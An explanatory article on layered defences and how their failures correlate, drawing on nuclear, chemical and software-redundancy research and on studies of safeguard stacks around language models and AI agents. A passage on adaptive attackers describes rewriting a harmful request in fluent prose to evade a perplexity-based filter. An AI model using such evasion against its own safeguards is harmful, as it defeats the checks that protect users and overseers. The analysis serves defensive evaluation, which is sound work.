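# Independence of defensive layers: when added security mechanisms help, overlap or weaken one another

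## What does it mean for defensive layers to be independent?

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, arranged so that an attack or accident must get past all of them to do harm. Designers of computer networks, nuclear power stations and chemical plants use it. Each safeguard is called a *layer*, though some fields prefer "barrier", "control" or "defence". A bank with a safe, a locked room around the safe and a guard outside the room has three layers, so it can tolerate an imperfect safe.

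Most explanations of why layered defense works rely on the layers being "independent", so that if the guard falls asleep, the lock still holds. But the word covers several properties, and a designer who has checked one of them can easily assume the others are present too.

*Functional independence* means that a layer works even when every other layer is absent, broken or under the attacker's control. A bank's safe is functionally independent of the guard if it stays locked even when the guard has been bribed.

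*Interference* happens when one layer makes another less effective or creates a new way in. For example, if a bank hires a guard and he keeps the safe's combination on a card in his wallet, a thief can now open the safe by stealing the card.

Two layers are *statistically independent* if one is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not the other misses it. A layer's *miss rate* is the share of attacks it lets through, and the *joint miss rate* is the share that all the layers let through. If two layers are statistically independent, their joint miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates, so two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the joint miss rate is still one in ten.

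James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, introduced the best-known picture of layered defences in 1990. Each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that move and change size over time. An accident happens when holes in all the slices momentarily line up and a hazard passes through. The picture works well for statistical independence, because holes that fall at random rarely line up, while ten slices with holes in the same place are no better than one. It works less well for the other properties, because it doesn't show whether one layer depends on another or whether a new layer has weakened an existing one. It also describes accidents, in which nobody is searching for a way through. An *adaptive attacker*, meaning one who studies the defences in place and changes the attack to suit them, looks for places where the holes overlap.

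### Having one property without the others

Small examples show how far apart these properties can be.

Suppose two malware scanners check every file arriving on a server. Each runs on its own machine and keeps working if someone switches off or hacks the other, so they are functionally independent. But both vendors buy their list of known malware from the same supplier, so the scanners miss the same new malware and are not statistically independent. The second scanner also came with a remote maintenance account on the server, and nobody changed the default password. An attacker who finds that account can bypass both scanners, so the layers are not free from interference either.

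Suppose a mail scanner unpacks and inspects attachments, and a second program inspects the unpacked files again and can only reject them. The second program does not weaken the scanner, so there is no interference. But the two layers are not functionally independent, because the second program receives no files to inspect if the scanner stops. They are not statistically independent either, because an attachment in a format that the scanner cannot unpack gets past both.

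Two layers can be statistically independent even if adding one weakens the other or both rely on a shared component. Suppose a laboratory door has a face-recognition camera that lets through 5 impostors in 100. The owner adds a fingerprint reader that lets through 10 in 100 and, to keep the queue moving, loosens the camera's settings so that it also lets through 10 in 100. In a trial, 1 impostor in 100 gets past both devices, as expected if their errors are statistically independent. But the camera is now less accurate than before, and the fingerprint reader draws its power from the camera's control box, so a burglar who smashes the box disables both. The trial could not have revealed this shared weakness because it tested only impostors, not physical attacks. Statistical independence is always relative to a set of attacks, and layers that are independent against one set can fail together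 against another.

The properties are somewhat related. If a layer keeps working when an attacker controls another layer, it should also keep working when that other layer runs as intended. Full functional independence therefore rules out most cases of one layer weakening another, but it doesn't prevent an added layer from giving attackers a new way in, such as the scanner's maintenance account.

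### Improvement without independence

*Monotonic improvement* means that each added layer leaves the system at least as secure as before, which is a weaker claim than independence. For example, a second copy of the same spam filter rejects exactly the messages the first rejects, so adding it leaves security unchanged. Proving monotonic improvement therefore doesn't show that extra layers make a system more secure.

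Monotonic improvement is also possible when layers interfere with each other to some extent. At the laboratory door, the share of impostors who got in fell from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, even though adding the new reader had made the camera less effective. Without the looser settings, the share would have fallen to 1 in 200, provided the two devices' misses were still unrelated.

*Restrict-only layers* are the natural candidates for monotonic improvement because they can refuse an action but can never grant one that another layer refused. If every layer must approve a request, adding a layer cannot let through a request that was previously blocked. Proofs of monotonic improvement build on this intuition, but they also assume that the new layer leaves the old ones unchanged. The drawback is *false refusals*, legitimate requests that a layer blocks. Two filters that each block 2% of legitimate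 requests may together block anywhere from 2% to 4%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

### A document store with a shared identity service

Suppose a company keeps its contracts in a document store behind three layers. A network gateway admits connections only from employees. The store has a login with its own list of passwords. The files are encrypted on disk, and a separate key server releases the keys only to employees allowed to read the files.

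This arrangement protects against many attacks. Someone who steals the disk gets only unreadable files, even if the gateway and login have failed. An outsider who guesses a password for the store still has to get through the gateway.

However, the gateway and the key server both check who is an employee by querying the same *identity service*, a central program that keeps the staff list and confirms people's identities. An attacker who takes over this service can register as an employee, get through the gateway and obtain the keys from the key server. Of the three layers in the company's diagram, only the login still protects against this attacker.

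The layers nevertheless pass the test of functional independence when the company compares them with one another. If the login is removed, the gateway still keeps outsiders out. If an attacker controls the gateway, the key server still refuses access, because it relies on the identity service, not the gateway. This comparison misses the identity service because that service is not itself a layer. The layers' reliance on it is a *hidden coupling*, a dependence between layers that the design does not show, such as a shared service or a shared assumption. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event or defect acts through such a coupling and disables several layers at once.

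Defenses for the same store can also interfere with one another. Suppose the gateway also scans uploaded documents for malware, and the company then starts encrypting documents on employees' laptops before upload. The encryption makes the files safer from theft, but it also prevents the scanner from reading them to check for malware.

### Where the principle comes from

The usual reference in computing is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists "least common mechanism" among eight design principles. The principle is to "Minimize the amount of mechanism common to more than one user", with the added condition that all users depend on it. Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with users of a shared computer. Any mechanism those users share is a possible path for information to leak from one to another, and it has to satisfy the most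 demanding of them. The principle extends easily to layers, and so to the identity service, but Saltzer and Schroeder did not make that extension themselves.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also describes a principle closer to layered defence, "separation of privilege". A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because the owner can put different programs, people or organisations in charge of each, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information. The paper credits this observation to Roger Needham and gives the bank deposit box as an example. The benefit depends on keeping the keys apart. In the document store, the gateway and the key server appear to be two separate keys, but whoever controls the identity service holds both.

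Saltzer and Schroeder also give a reason for sharing. Their principle of "economy of mechanism" calls for small and simple designs, since people have to inspect protection code line by line to find its flaws. They approve of a supervisor program (the part of the system that controls all the others) that protects itself with the same hardware that separates the users. A second, separate mechanism would have added more to inspect and more places for mistakes. The two principles conflict here, and Saltzer and Schroeder give no formula for weighing them. They write that their principles "serve best as warnings".

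Nuclear engineers arrived at the question by another road. According to the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the early concept had three levels and later grew to five:

1. prevent abnormal operation;
2. detect and control it if it occurs;
3. control the accidents that the designers planned for;
4. limit severe accidents that go beyond those plans;
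5. reduce the harm from radiation that escapes, through emergency response outside the plant.

Failures at one level should not spread to the next, and the group called the independence of the levels "a key element" in achieving that. It also warned that a fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and destroy the means of dealing with it. For a few events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, the group accepted that independent levels may not be feasible. Designers then rely instead on several precautions against the event itself, such as better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins.

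Under Requirement 7 of the IAEA's current design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), the "levels of defence in depth shall be independent as far as is practicable." A paragraph added after the Fukushima accident gives the purpose as "to avoid the failure of one level reducing the effectiveness of other levels", which amounts to functional independence, though the paragraph doesn't use that term. Requirement 8 addresses interference by requiring plant designers to integrate safety measures, security measures and the accounting of nuclear material "so that they do not compromise one another".

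The qualifier "as far as is practicable" matters because full independence is unattainable, according to TECDOC-1791, the IAEA's technical document on applying the standard. The levels stand on the same site, face the same earthquakes, and share a containment building, a control room and a crew. The document therefore recommends interpreting "independence" as a degree of independence, to be made as high as possible. It also notes that fully separating the ordinary control system from the system that corrects small deviations could add more complexity than the safety benefit justifies. Saltzer and Schroeder's two principles conflict in the same way.

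According to that document, a reactor should need the third level no more than once in 100 reactor-years, and the third level should fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying these rates gives one failure every 100,000 to 1,000,000 reactor-years. But the multiplication is valid only if the event that created the demand has not also damaged the third level.

Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, points out that the successive physical barriers around a nuclear reactor are not independent, because each one only detects or delays an intruder and all of them need a response force to stop the intruder. If the guards never come, the delay added by an extra fence is useless.

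The chemical industry has the most explicit test of independence. In the 1990s, companies developed layer of protection analysis, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes as combining the estimated frequency of a triggering event with the probability that each protection layer fails when needed. The calculation includes only layers that qualify as an "independent protection layer". AIChE's glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer* defines this as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario, and that neither the triggering event nor "the action of any other protection layer" can impair. The entry lists seven attributes that such a layer needs, including independence, reliability, regular auditing, control over who can alter the layer, and management of later changes.

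*Safeguards and IPLs*, a manual from the manufacturer GE, gives the example of a high-pressure vessel. If the liquid in it drops too low, pressure can escape downstream and rupture other equipment. A controller monitors the level and closes a valve in time. A low-level alarm counts as a separate layer because it has its own connections to the vessel and its own hardware, so it still works when the controller fails. But an alarm also needs someone to act on it. The British safety regulator HSE (2016) warns that operators often both run the process and respond when it goes wrong, which makes their independence hard to demonstrate. An operator who has misjudged the level in the vessel may well disbelieve the alarm too.

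The chemical industry's definition also requires a layer to survive the event that starts the trouble, which a comparison of layers with one another leaves out. For the document store, the number of layers that count therefore depends on how the attack begins. The gateway and the encryption both count if the attacker starts by guessing a store password, but neither counts if the attacker starts with a stolen administrator account on the identity service.

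## How much protection do layers add when their failures are related?

When layers fail independently, the share of attacks that all of them miss is the product of their miss rates. Lohn's *Defense in Depth* (2019) gives this as pⁿ for n layers that each miss a share p of attacks, so three layers that each miss 10% together miss 0.1%. If N attackers try, and their successes are also independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. With a hundred attackers and layers that each miss 10%, that chance is 63% for two layers and about 10% for three.

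Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers also saves a great deal of testing. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review research on running two or more separately written programs side by side, so that one can cover for another. They calculate that showing with 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure. Engineers completed such a test for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor. By the same calculation, a limit of one failure in 100 takes only about 460 demands. Someone with two components could therefore test each on about 460 demands without a failure, multiply the two limits, and claim one failure in 10,000. But the tests alone support a limit of only one in 100, and the rest of the claim depends on the components failing independently, which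 the tests didn't examine.

### The exact rule for two layers

For two layers, there is an exact correction to the product rule. Give each layer a score of 1 on every attack it misses and 0 on every attack it stops. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of scores. Then:

joint miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

This follows from the definition of correlation. The product of the two scores is 1 only on attacks that both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ gives the covariance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)).

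Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), they jointly miss 1%. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, they miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%. The second layer is still worth having, since it stops 63 of every 100 attacks that the first one misses, but an independent layer would stop 90. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a study of filters around language models, makes the same point that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first admits, and that correlation only reduces the gain.

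The correlation ρ between two layers' misses is easy to misread because it can reach 1 only if their miss rates are equal. If p₁ is the smaller rate and p₂ the larger, the highest possible correlation is √(p₁(1−p₂)/(p₂(1−p₁))), which is about 0.30 for layers that miss 1% and 10%. A correlation of 0.3 means partial overlap when both layers miss 10%, but with miss rates of 1% and 10% it means that the weaker layer stops almost nothing that the stronger one misses.

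For the same correlation between failures, the product rule underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are good. If two layers each have miss rate p and their failures have correlation ρ, the true joint rate is 1 + ρ(1−p)/p times the product. With ρ = 0.1, that is 1.9 times the product if each layer misses 10%, about 11 times if each misses 1%, and about 100 times if each misses 0.1%. Lohn concludes that dependence hurts most when a defender relies on many weak layers. The two results differ because Lohn fixes a factor f instead of the correlation, and multiplies the joint rate by f for every layer after the first. The joint rate for n layers is then fⁿ⁻¹pⁿ, so the effect of dependence grows with the number of layers.

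With three layers, knowing how often each pair fails together is not enough to determine how often all three do. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks and every pair jointly misses 1%, as if the layers were independent. All three together could still miss anything from 0 to 1%, whereas the product rule gives 0.1%. At 1%, the third layer stops nothing that gets past the other two. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) similarly doubted that a single correlation figure could describe joint failures, because the chance of failing together probably varies from one input to the next. They built their model around that variation.

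### Why separately built layers miss the same attacks

Eckhardt and Lee wrote their report for NASA when engineers were considering redundant software for uses such as flight control. Several teams would write the same program without talking to one another, and the programs would vote on each output. The question was whether programs written independently would also fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee's argument also applies to defences if we replace "program" with "layer" and "input" with "attack".

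Imagine all the layers that competent teams might build for a particular job. For an attack x, let θ(x) be the share of those layers that would miss it. This is the attack's *difficulty*. Now pick two layers at random, separately. On attack x, the chance that both miss is θ(x)², because the picks have nothing to do with each other. To get the joint miss rate, average this over all attacks. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

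joint miss = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product rule. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if every attack that can occur is equally hard to stop. So if some attacks are harder than others, layers that different teams built in complete isolation will, on average, miss the same attacks more often than the product rule predicts.

For example, suppose half of all attacks are hard to stop, and each of two layers misses 19% of the hard attacks and 1% of the easy ones. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. If the layers fail independently within each group, both miss 3.61% of the hard attacks and 0.01% of the easy ones, or 1.81% of all attacks. Both would miss only 1% if their failures were independent across all attacks. The rate is higher because an attack that gets past the first layer has a 95% chance of being a hard one, which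 raises the second layer's chance of missing it from 10% to 18.1%.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a model that Hughes published in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's. If one of two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

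The gap can be far larger than 1.81% against 1% when hard cases are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini invent an example with five possible inputs. One of them makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four are rare, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each. A randomly chosen program then fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs suggests that both will fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures. Security may often be similar, with many crude attacks that any layer stops and a few clever ones that most layers miss.

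Each added layer stops a smaller fraction of the attacks that reach it, because the attacks that remain are mostly hard ones. In the example with difficulties of 0.19 and 0.01, each further layer soon lets through about 19% of what reaches it, not 10%. Five layers jointly miss 0.0124% of attacks, about twelve times the 0.001% that multiplying their individual miss rates gives. If some attacks get past every available layer, adding layers cannot bring the joint miss rate below the share of those attacks.

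Eckhardt and Lee modeled a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with some inputs harder than others. A majority vote needed 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion. If the failures had been independent, five would have been enough. Eckhardt and Lee also found cases in which adding programs made the vote less reliable, because more than half of all programs failed on certain inputs. Adding a security layer can't weaken protection in this way if any one layer can block an attack and the new layer doesn't change the existing ones.

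The model leaves out anything two layers share besides the attack they face. If they also share a component, such as the identity service in the document store, they can fail together even when attacks are equally difficult, and the joint failure rate will be higher than the formula gives.

Eckhardt and Lee's result also describes an average over all the pairs that teams might have built. A particular pair may do better or worse, and may even have no failures in common. Measuring θ requires many separately built versions of the same layer, which hardly anyone has outside experiments such as Knight and Leveson's, with its 27 programs. The result is therefore a good reason not to multiply the layers' failure probabilities, but it doesn't provide a better number to use instead.

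### Layers with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same population, so that whatever was hard for one team was hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. They let the teams work by different methods, which could mean different programming languages or different ways of testing. An attack x now has two difficulties, θA(x) for layers built by method A and θB(x) for layers built by method B. The joint miss rate becomes:

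joint miss = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case two layers together miss fewer attacks than independent layers would. Suppose again that A misses each attack in one half with probability 0.19 and each attack in the other half with probability 0.01, but that B has the opposite pattern. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks on average. In either half, the chance that both miss an attack is 0.19 × 0.01, so the joint miss rate is 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% expected from independent layers.

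So layers whose failures are negatively correlated can protect better than independent ones. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application, and thought positive correlation likely even between different methods. Their review mentions one experiment that found a negative correlation, but the experimenters had planted the errors, and the review calls the case rather contrived.

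Using different methods for two layers can be worthwhile even when their failures remain positively correlated. The joint miss rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the geometric mean of the joint miss rates for two A layers and for two B layers. If those two pairs are equally good, mixing methods can't raise the joint miss rate on average, and it will usually lower it.

If one method is much weaker than the other, combining them can protect less well than using the stronger method twice, even when their weaknesses are opposite. Suppose B misses 20% of the attacks that are hard for A and 90% of those that are easy for A. A and B together then miss 2.35% of attacks, while two layers built by method A miss 1.81%.

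Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide several layers among a few methods. When any single layer can stop the attack, and there are five layers and three equally good methods, it is better to build two layers with each of two methods and one with the third than to split them three, one and one. This result doesn't carry over to majority votes. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, one can construct cases in which a majority vote among three programs built by different methods is less reliable than one among three built by the same method, even though all the methods are equally good on average. The usual advice to diversify is therefore safer when any one layer can stop an attack than when detectors decide by majority vote.

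### One event that disables several layers

Common-cause failures call for a different calculation. If someone takes over the document store's identity service, the gateway and the key server fail together because of that event, and it doesn't matter how difficult the attack would otherwise have been for either of them. Reliability engineers often handle such events with the *beta factor*, written β. Littlewood describes it as the probability that, when one channel of a system fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. If each of two layers fails with probability p, a simple version of the calculation is:

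joint failure = βp + ((1−β)p)²

The first term covers the common cause, and the second covers both layers failing separately. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.1% and separate failures contribute 0.0081%, for a total of about 0.108%. If the layers failed independently, the total would be 0.01%.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so a third layer exposed to the same event only lowers the total failure rate from 0.108% to 0.100%. A third independent layer would have cut it a hundredfold. Removing the shared dependence therefore makes more sense here than adding another layer that has it.

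β can be large. Littlewood cites engineers who in 1981 reported values from 0.07 to 0.4 for hardware. At p = 0.01, those values give joint failure rates from 0.08% to 0.40%. The same engineers considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands. Allowing for common causes lowers that limit to about 5 in 1,000.

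Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve, but found little hard evidence either way. Careful testing may remove the faults peculiar to each layer while leaving the shared ones in place. Suppose a common cause makes both layers fail 0.1% of the time, and engineers reduce each layer's other failures from 0.9% to 0.1%. Each layer now fails 0.2% of the time instead of 1%. An analyst who still used β = 0.1 would expect a joint failure rate of about 0.02%. The true rate is still 0.1%, which is half of each layer's failure rate, so β has risen to 0.5.

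### Counting how many layers a stack is worth

A joint miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the individual layers are. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, proposes a measure that takes this into account, as part of a study of checks on what AI agents do. The *number of multiplication-equivalent layers* is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each missed attacks at the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates:

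equivalent layers = ln(joint miss) / ln(geometric mean miss)

Two layers that each miss 10% and jointly miss 3.7% provide as much protection as ln(0.037)/ln(0.1), or 1.43, independent layers. The table applies this measure to the examples above.

| Pair of layers | Each misses | Product rule | Both miss | Correlation ρ | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical misses | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1 | 1.00 |
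| Correlation of 0.3 | 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 0.30 | 1.43 |
| Same attacks hard for both | 10% | 1% | 1.81% | 0.09 | 1.74 |
| Opposite attacks hard | 10% | 1% | 0.19% | −0.09 | 2.72 |
| Common cause, β = 0.1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.108% | 0.10 | 1.48 |

The pair of layers with a common cause of failure has almost the same correlation as the pair that is less effective against the same attacks, but it is equivalent to fewer independent layers. Its individual layers are better, so even a small overlap in their failures removes more of the protection that a second layer should have added.

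The count can stay above 1 even when one layer is completely redundant. Two layers can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, so the lowest possible count, which Yang calls the floor, is ln(smallest miss rate)/ln(geometric mean miss rate). The floor is 1 when the miss rates are equal, but 1.33 for layers that miss 1% and 10%. A count of 1.33 for that pair would mean that the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang reports the floor beside each count, and sometimes also how far the count has risen from the floor towards the actual number of layers.

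The count also doesn't measure how many attacks the stack stops. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks have a count of 2 but let through 25%. Two layers that miss the same 1% of attacks have a count of only 1, but they protect better because they let through only 1%. If a trial finds no attack that gets past every layer, it can give only a lower limit on the count. This will happen often in small trials. With two independent layers that each miss 10%, about 37% of trials with 100 attacks would find no attack that gets past both.

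### When the attacker chooses the attack

The beta factor and the models of varying difficulty come from reliability engineering, where nobody picks the inputs to cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argued that a probabilistic approach is also valid for security, and that some of the basic insights about redundancy carry over.

It makes sense to speak of a layer's probability of missing an attack, even though many layers either always miss a given attack or always catch it. Ordinary software likewise fails every time on the inputs that trigger its faults. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain, the uncertainty there is about which input will come next. A defender is similarly uncertain about what an attacker knows and will try.

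Miss rates and correlations depend on how often each attack occurs, and an attacker can change that. The two layers that are weak against the same attacks jointly miss 1.81% of the usual mixture. An attacker who works out which half of the attacks is harder to catch, and sends only those, gets past both layers 3.61% of the time. The attacker's chances have nearly doubled even though the correlation has fallen to zero, because the layers are statistically independent within that half. With the pair that has opposite weaknesses, the attacker gains nothing by choosing one half, since the layers jointly miss 0.19% of attacks in either.

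Even so, 0.19% of attacks get through, and a persistent attacker needs to find only one of them. Someone who guesses blindly will need about 530 attempts on average, compared with 100 for two layers that each miss 10% of attacks independently, and 27 if the same two layers have a joint miss rate of 3.7%. The joint miss rate can therefore be a rough measure of the work needed to break in, but this assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt, or can practise on a copy of the system, may need far fewer. An attack that has worked once can also work every time unless the defender notices and fixes the gap.

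This is why an adaptive attacker may succeed more often than the average over ordinary attacks. An attacker with access to the same attacks can at least match that average by picking among them at random. Yang didn't measure adaptive attacks, and warns that a pair worth nearly two layers on such a test may not protect as well against an attack aimed at what both layers miss.

Testing each layer separately against an adaptive attacker doesn't solve the problem either. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the attacker will then use a different attack on each layer. The attacker might rewrite a harmful request in fluent prose to get it past a filter that looks for improbable text, but that won't help against a second filter that judges the meaning. Both filters could fail every separate test even if no single attack gets past the two together. Multiplying or intersecting the separate results can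 also overstate the protection, because layers often run in sequence, and one that alters a request changes what the next one receives.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat an attack on the assembled stack as a separate measurement that the other two kinds of test can't replace. A successful attack shows that the stack can be broken, but a more skilled or patient attacker might still succeed where one has failed. A true upper limit therefore needs an argument that covers every attack the adversary could make.

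## How often do separately built defences fail together?

Experiments confirm that separately built defences fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict, although a second defence usually still catches much of what the first lets through. Outside AI, the most careful test used redundant software, and the closest thing to a security test used antivirus engines.

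### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Eckhardt and Lee modelled *N-version programming*, in which separately written programs vote on each output. Its supporters expected that these programs would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine.

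Each student wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any reference books. A finished program had to pass 200 random tests, and each program got a different set because a common one might have removed the same mistake from every program. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. For each input a program produced 241 results, and any difference from the results of a trusted reference program counted as a failure.

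Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

When any layer of a defence can stop an attack, the important figure is how often both layers in a pair fail together. Knight and Leveson's published counts give enough detail to calculate this for the average pair, and to calculate the failure rate of the average trio that decides by majority vote.

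| | Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair | 13 | 0.36 |
| Majority of a trio | 37 | 1.1 |

The average pair of programs failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicts. Adding a second program would still have made the system modestly safer, since it would have covered about 98% of the first one's failures. But multiplying the two failure rates would have given an estimate of one failure in three million, which is far too low.

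Pairs of programs also varied widely around the average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of the same inputs, so it would have been useless as a backup. If their failures were independent, the two would be expected to share fewer than one failure across the million inputs. Another Irvine program failed 260 times without sharing a failure with any of the nine Virginia programs. Knowing where the programmers studied or whether they had talked to each other would not have distinguished these pairs.

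### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. They suggested that some parts of the problem may be harder, or that ordinary testing may catch one-off slips but miss the subtle errors that many people make.

One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

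However, programs can share a mistake and still rarely fail on the same input. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. This fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

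Conversely, some of the correlated failures that Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* came from errors that looked quite different from one another. Certain unusual inputs caused trouble in several parts of the solution, so one program might go wrong at one step and a second program at another. This fits the model of varying difficulty and makes shared failures hard to predict from reading the code. Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor changes to how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such failures.

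### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment angered some supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to propose the method, and several of his former students. Nearly five years after first presenting the work, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

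Avizienis argued that the students had followed a casual process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs ran. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than any from UCLA with a published failure rate. In one UCLA experiment the average program failed on 27% of its 100 inputs, compared with 0.07% of inputs in theirs, though they acknowledged that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. They also doubted that more testing would help with shared faults. A later study by Shimeall and Leveson, using eight versions of a program, had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, which may well be because testers overlook the same odd cases as programmers.

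The critics also had their own experiment, in which six programs in six languages had contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. This seems logically right to me, and their own fault analysis had just supplied examples. They also said that the UCLA group had not tested whether its failures were independent, and that its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

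Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong answer only when a majority of the programs make the same error. If two programs fail in different ways, the system at least detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no answer when one is needed. The objection matters even less for security layers, because two filters that let the same attack through have given the same wrong answer, even if they failed for different reasons.

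The complaints about scale have more force. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, students wrote them, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson had said in their original paper that the result might not extend to other programs. But the critics' experiments also used students and small programs, and experience didn't obviously help. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience shared failures with a student at the other university who had none.

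The best answer to the critics was a second experiment, led by NASA. Four universities produced 20 programs from one specification, using a method close to UCLA's, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the group again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote the published report, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Voting still helped, as the average program failed 0.6% of the time and the average voting trio 0.02%.

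### The same test with coding agents

Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI systems that write software. They made 69 attempts by combining 23 language models, run through five coding tools, with three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

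Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The gap looks smaller than in 1986 because one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, inflates the expected number. The 13 programs written in Pascal, the language of the original experiment, had 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of them the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a geometric error. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which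 can be much larger. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to compare angles, even though Knight and Leveson had believed that no ambiguity in the specification caused the shared faults of 1986. The models also share much of their training data, so the experiment can't distinguish failures caused by the difficulty of the problem from failures caused by shared training.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this drop came from outvoting the one very poor program. Without that program, the average single program would have failed on about 173 inputs. Ron and colleagues take the drop as strong evidence that the technique is useful, but the gain was modest for someone who already had a decent program, since 56% of single programs had no failures, compared with 68% of trios.

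### Antivirus engines

Antivirus engines are closer to security layers. Different companies build them, and a user can block a file if any one engine flags it. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) sent 1,599 pieces of malware, collected by decoy computers in 2008, to 32 engines through VirusTotal, a web service that checks a file with many vendors' products. They resubmitted each sample daily for up to 30 days and counted each day as a separate test. Six engines missed the malware in more than 10% of the tests, and the researchers dropped them to avoid overstating the benefit of adding a second engine.

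None of the remaining 26 engines caught everything on its own, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did, or about a quarter, as did just over half of the trios. Ten engines missed between 1% and 10% of the tests when used alone, while every pair missed less than 1%. So adding a second engine helped a great deal if the first was mediocre.

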